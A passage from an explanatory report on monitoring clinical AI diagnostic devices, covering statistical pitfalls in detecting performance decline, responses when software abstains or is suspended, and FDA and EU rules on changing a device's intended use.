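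Small errors in a substitute can badly distort the result when the disease is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and software with 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens them all. Billing codes correctly identify 180 of the 200 but also wrongly mark 1% of the healthy patients, or 98 patients. If the coding errors are unrelated to the software's errors, the software will have flagged about 166 of the 278 patients with the code, so its sensitivity will appear to be 60% instead of 87%.

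If the hospital later halves the number of healthy people it wrongly codes, the apparent sensitivity will rise to about 71%, even though only the coding has changed. That rise could mask a real fall in sensitivity during the same period. The hospital therefore needs to check the codes against full examinations from time to time, which again means collecting some real outcomes.

### False alarms from repeated testing

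A hospital that tests every month gives chance more opportunities to cause an alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and uses new patients, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Ten monitors, for example one for each of ten patient groups, would average six false alarms a year. Staff who investigate several and find nothing may stop taking the alarms seriously.

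To keep the chance of any false alarm in 12 monthly tests below 5%, the hospital could make each test stricter, with a false-alarm chance of about 0.4%. Each test would then need about 155 confirmed cases instead of 83 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 77%. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods designed for many simultaneous monitors. Some of these limit the expected share of alarms that are false, which suits a hospital that can tolerate an occasional wasted investigation.

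A hospital needs a fixed point of comparison to detect a gradual decline. If sensitivity falls by one percentage point a month, a test that compares each month with the one before will rarely detect the decline, even after a ten-point fall. The hospital should compare new results with the sensitivity originally claimed, or use a control chart that adds up small shortfalls over time.

When real declines are rare, even a well-designed test's alarms will often be false. Suppose 100 clinics each run one test a year, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real decline. If performance has fallen at five of them, the tests will correctly identify about four and raise about five false alarms at the other 95. More than half of the alarms would come from clinics whose software still works as promised.

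## What should happen when the boundary is crossed, and who may redraw it?

An alarm helps patients only if staff know what to do next. A clinic can withhold one result, use a different test or stop using the software, but each can leave some patients worse off. Sometimes it is better to widen the boundary to include the excluded patients, but that usually requires new evidence and a regulator's agreement.

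### Matching the response to the problem

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | One patient or image falls outside the boundary | The patient never gets another examination |
| Give the result with a warning | The user can judge the case independently | Staff ignore the warning or cannot act on it |
| Require a second test | A different test is available soon | Delay, or the same error twice |
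| Return to usual care | The hospital still has the staff for it | Usual care may be slower or less accurate |
| Suspend at one site | Performance has fallen at that site | Patients whom the software served well lose it too |
| Withdraw everywhere | The fault is in the device itself | Sites where it works have no replacement ready |

A warning is useful only to someone who can check the answer. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a monitor that estimates how uncertain a brain-bleed detector is about each scan and alerts the clinician when confidence is low, so that a radiologist can read the scan more carefully. The staff who operate IDx-DR cannot read retinal photographs, so if they received a warning, they could only refer the patient.

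A second test works best when it fails for different reasons from the first. A second photograph can replace a blurred one, but a teenager's reflective retina will look much the same in both and may cause the same false alarm.

The response should also be about as broad as the problem. If one patient is pregnant, the software can abstain for her alone. If a hospital's new blood analyser has changed what the readings mean, the hospital should suspend the software until someone has recalibrated it, while other hospitals keep using it. If the latest version is faulty, the manufacturer can return every site to the previous one. The IMDRF draft on managing AI devices therefore advises manufacturers to track which version each site runs.

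In *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose a software layer that would automate some of these responses. It would compare each request with the program's registered population and limits, and block any that fall outside them. Every block would have a defined trigger, a fallback and a named owner. The proposal is a design without test results, and they acknowledge that even a technically correct block can fail if it burdens staff with alerts.

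### The harm from giving no answer

In the earlier screening example, about 1.6% of the people tested were harmed by a missed case, which is within the 2% limit. But that figure leaves out people who receive no result.

Suppose 24% of the people without a result have retinopathy, and half of those go unexamined for a year. Then 12% of this group come to harm. If the software gives no result for one person in ten, the overall rate is

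0.90 × 1.56% + 0.10 × 12% = 2.6%

The program now exceeds its limit, though it is as accurate as before on the people it assesses. To stay within the limit, it could leave at most about 4% of people without a result, close to the rate in the IDx-DR trial.

A better fallback could solve the problem without any change to the software. If staff booked an eye examination before each of these patients left the clinic, and 90% attended, the rate of harm in this group would fall to 2.4% and the overall rate to about 1.6%.

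The fallback therefore belongs in the risk analysis. Under a specification that counts only wrong results, a device that never gave a result would count as perfectly safe. The manufacturer should treat "no result" as a hazardous situation of its own, and estimate how many patients without a result will get another test and how long they will wait for it.

Suspending the software can do harm in the same way. Suppose a clinic screens 100 people a week, 24 of whom have retinopathy, and the local specialist can examine 40. A monitor shows that the software's sensitivity has fallen to 60%, while its specificity is still 90%. The software flags 22 people, and the specialist finds about 14 cases among them. If the clinic suspends the software and sends the specialist 40 people at random, she will find only about 10 cases.

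The clinic could instead keep the software running and give the specialist's 18 spare appointments to people with negative results. That would raise the total to about 17 cases and also show how many cases the software is missing. The calculation does not account for false reassurance, and about seven people with retinopathy would still go home with a negative result each week. If the specialist could see all 100 people, suspending the software would clearly be better.

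Software can fail to give a result quite often. In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) describe a platform they built and installed at six Canadian sites. At the Montreal Heart Institute, in June and July 2026, the platform handled 607 jobs for three models that read angiograms, which are X-ray films of the heart's arteries. It rejected 92 of them (15.2%) before any model ran, because the files did not contain the kind of images the models need.

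One angiogram can produce a job for each of the three models, so the 92 rejections could have come from as few as 31 angiograms. Kadoury and colleagues do not report what happened to those patients. One of the models estimates how well the heart pumps. Doctors can also measure this with ultrasound, but it is often unavailable during the procedure. The platform shows a reason beside every job that did not run, which makes it harder for staff to mistake a missing result for a normal one.

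### Strict exclusion or access?

Some exclusions are based on a known danger. Retinopathy can progress quickly during pregnancy, for instance, so a negative result may soon be out of date. Other groups have not taken part in enough testing. Excluding every such group would deny IDx-DR to Asian patients, for example. Clinics would then collect no data on how well the software works for them, and the lack of evidence could become permanent.

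How much an excluded group loses depends on the care its members would get instead. Let *s* be the software's sensitivity in that group, *a* the share of flagged people who go on to see a specialist, and *f* the share who see one if the clinic just refers everybody. If nobody with a negative result seeks another examination, the software leads to more diagnoses whenever

*s* > *f* / *a*

In the Baltimore trial of young people with diabetes, *f* was 22% and *a* was 64%, so the software would find more cases than referral if its sensitivity exceeded 34%. If 60% of people attended after a referral, its sensitivity would have to exceed 94%. Strict exclusion therefore does patients little harm where usual care works well, but a great deal of harm where it works poorly.

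This comparison leaves out false alarms and false reassurance, and the 64% comes from just 25 flagged patients.

There is also a good argument for strictness, because people in an untested group would bear the risk of unmeasured errors, and a manufacturer that can already sell to them has less reason to pay for a study.

A clinic can often avoid the choice by including the group and requiring a second test for everyone in it. A specialist could read every photograph from Asian patients until the clinic had about 44 confirmed cases, enough to estimate a sensitivity of around 87% to within 10 percentage points. That would take about 180 patients at a prevalence of 24%. The specialist's readings would protect those patients in the meantime, and the clinic would then know whether it could safely drop the second test.

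### Changing the boundary in the United States

A clinician's decision to use a device off-label does not change its label. The manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

A 2022 law created another route, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their effects.

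Under the FDA's December 2024 edition of this guidance, a manufacturer could retrain the model on new data from the same intended-use population or accept images from another make of scanner. It could also add a claim about a subgroup of the patients already covered, once it has enough data. The plan should state whether a change will apply everywhere or only at certain sites, and whether software will make it automatically.

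By law, every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also believes changes should generally stay within the indications for use, because it is hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for a new condition or patient group. The agency allows some exceptions, such as naming another device the software can work with.

The table applies these rules to the American label for IDx-DR. The FDA has not ruled on these particular cases.

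| Proposed change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more photographs of Asian adults | Probably, because the label already covers them |
| Add a second camera model | Possibly, under the exception for additional devices |
| Lower the minimum age from 22 to 12 | Probably not, because it adds new patients to the indications |
| Detect glaucoma as well | No, because it changes the intended use |

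With a plan, the manufacturer may not need a second application, but it still has to do the testing. Suppose the plan allows a new camera if a study rules out a sensitivity below 80%. If the true sensitivity with that camera is 87%, the study would need about 230 people with the disease to have an 80% chance of passing. At a prevalence of 24%, the manufacturer would have to test nearly 1,000 people, slightly more than the original IDx-DR trial enrolled.

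The plan's pass mark also needs a fixed minimum, such as 85% sensitivity. Otherwise, if each new version may be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could reduce sensitivity from 87% to 77%.

US law has a similar safeguard for later products. When a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a change plan, it must use the version the FDA reviewed before any changes were made under the plan. It can use a modified version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

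A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new submission. The FDA says this would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded, which can lead to seizure or a court injunction.

### When someone else changes the purpose in Europe

Under Article 16 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance with the Regulation, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. This can make a hospital or company legally responsible for the device.

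Article 25 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar rule for the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market. Someone else becomes the provider if they change a system's purpose so that it becomes "high-risk", or substantially modify a system that is already high-risk. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body must check the device.

For example, a hospital might take a chatbot sold for office work and set it up to look for skin cancer in photographs. The hospital could then become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's developer would normally have to cooperate and supply technical information, but not if it had clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The hospital could therefore lack the information it needs to carry out its duties.

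Neither article specifies exactly when off-label use becomes a change of purpose. A doctor who makes an exception and uses software meant for adults on one child has probably not become a manufacturer, but a hospital that writes its own instructions for screening all children with that software would have a much weaker case for saying it hasn't.

The AI Act also allows something like the FDA's change plans. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original conformity assessment.

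Manufacturers' obligations under the Medical Device Regulation are already in force, but the AI Act's high-risk obligations for AI in medical devices are not. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

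### Who watches the software in practice?

The IMDRF draft places the legal duty to monitor a device on its manufacturer, but acknowledges that manufacturers may depend on hospitals to collect much of the data. It is a technical framework, not a regulation, so countries can decide how much of it to adopt.

Under the draft, checks begin before clinicians rely on the software. A manufacturer can test the installation on the hospital's past records or run a supervised trial if the workflow is complicated. It can also release the software at a few sites first to find problems before they affect patients everywhere.

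The draft distinguishes two ways of adapting software to a site. Customisation means choosing among settings the manufacturer has already validated, while localisation means retraining the model on local data. In Europe, a hospital that localised a device on its own initiative might take on the manufacturer's obligations, because retraining could affect the device's compliance.

The IMDRF wants manufacturers to set thresholds in advance for investigating a decline in performance once the software is in use. It suggests checking how often clinicians override the output, since frequent overrides can reveal a problem even when the model seems to be working as expected. For language models, it suggests reviewing logs of users' requests to find uses outside the intended purpose.

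The draft also covers retiring a device. The manufacturer should tell sites when support will end and why, help them move to an alternative where appropriate, and keep the records that the law requires. A sudden shutdown could leave a clinic as short of specialist appointments as a suspension would.

PACS-AI shows how a hospital can build some of these checks into its own systems. A model cannot appear on clinicians' screens without a label stating its intended use, eligible population, performance by subgroup and known failures. It must also pass a silent trial, in which it runs on current patients without clinicians seeing its output. If the platform later detects a problem, such as a growing gap between patient groups, the model goes back to silent testing. If that does not resolve the problem, the hospital returns to an earlier version.

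An audit of the models in the registry found one label that named the wrong type of scan and several models with missing files. Kadoury and colleagues also found that the same model could give different results with different versions of the underlying software. They now send ten test examinations with each model so that a hospital can check that it gets the expected answers.

The label should include results by subgroup. If DeepRV's label said only "patients having an angiogram", it would hide where the model performs poorly. DeepRV estimates how well the right side of the heart pumps, and its AUC in internal testing was 0.80. For severe heart attacks caused by a blockage in the right coronary artery, the AUC was only 0.55, barely better than guessing. That artery supplies most of the right side of the heart, so the model performed worst in patients for whom the estimate is especially important.

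Clinicians' ratings are a weaker check. Over 13 weeks, 78.1% of the 638 ratings at the Montreal Heart Institute were positive, but clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports. They were also more likely to review cases that the software had flagged or that they disagreed with, so the ratings do not measure accuracy. Kadoury and colleagues have not yet shown that the platform improves patients' health, and most of its models have not completed a prospective trial.

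### Should the developer or the hospital pay?

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that in the United States it is unclear who should set the rules for clinical AI, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong. They discuss guidance for hospitals from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI.

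In its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025), the FDA sought views on monitoring, including what should trigger a closer look at a device and how organisations respond when its performance declines. The FDA said it was not proposing any new policy.

Hospitals want developers to do more of the monitoring. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) calls for risk-based monitoring standards for vendors and developers. The association also warned that some rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI themselves, according to MedTech Dive. The American College of Surgeons likewise wanted vendors, not surgeons, to be responsible. Device companies replied that existing controls were enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

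The hospitals' concern about small sites is well founded, because the number of examinations needed to detect a decline does not depend on a hospital's size. In the earlier example, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 87% to 77% took about 350 full eye examinations. If each costs $100, the total is $35,000, which is $35 per patient at a clinic that screens 1,000 people a year and $1.75 at a hospital system that screens 20,000.

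Making developers pay would create a similar problem for small companies. PYMNTS's *Healthcare AI Rules Shift Risk From Regulators to Hospitals* points out that large companies can spread the cost of monitoring across many products and customers, while a startup may need a sophisticated system before it has the revenue to pay for one.

Liability law may not put the cost on the party best able to prevent harm. PYMNTS explains that under the American "learned intermediary" doctrine, a manufacturer may meet its legal obligation by warning the physician or hospital. A warning at the time of sale does little to protect patients from a decline in performance that begins two years later and that the hospital may be unable to detect.

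Monitoring requires information from both developers and hospitals. A developer can compare results across sites and knows when the software has changed, while a hospital knows which patients turned out to have the disease and when it bought a new scanner. It would make sense for developers to design the monitoring and pay for most of it, including the extra examinations at small sites, and for hospitals to supply the patient outcomes.

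Hospitals should be able to suspend the software without the developer's permission, since a developer loses money when a site stops using its product. For the same reason, the hospital and the developer should agree before installation on how large a decline in performance would lead to suspension.
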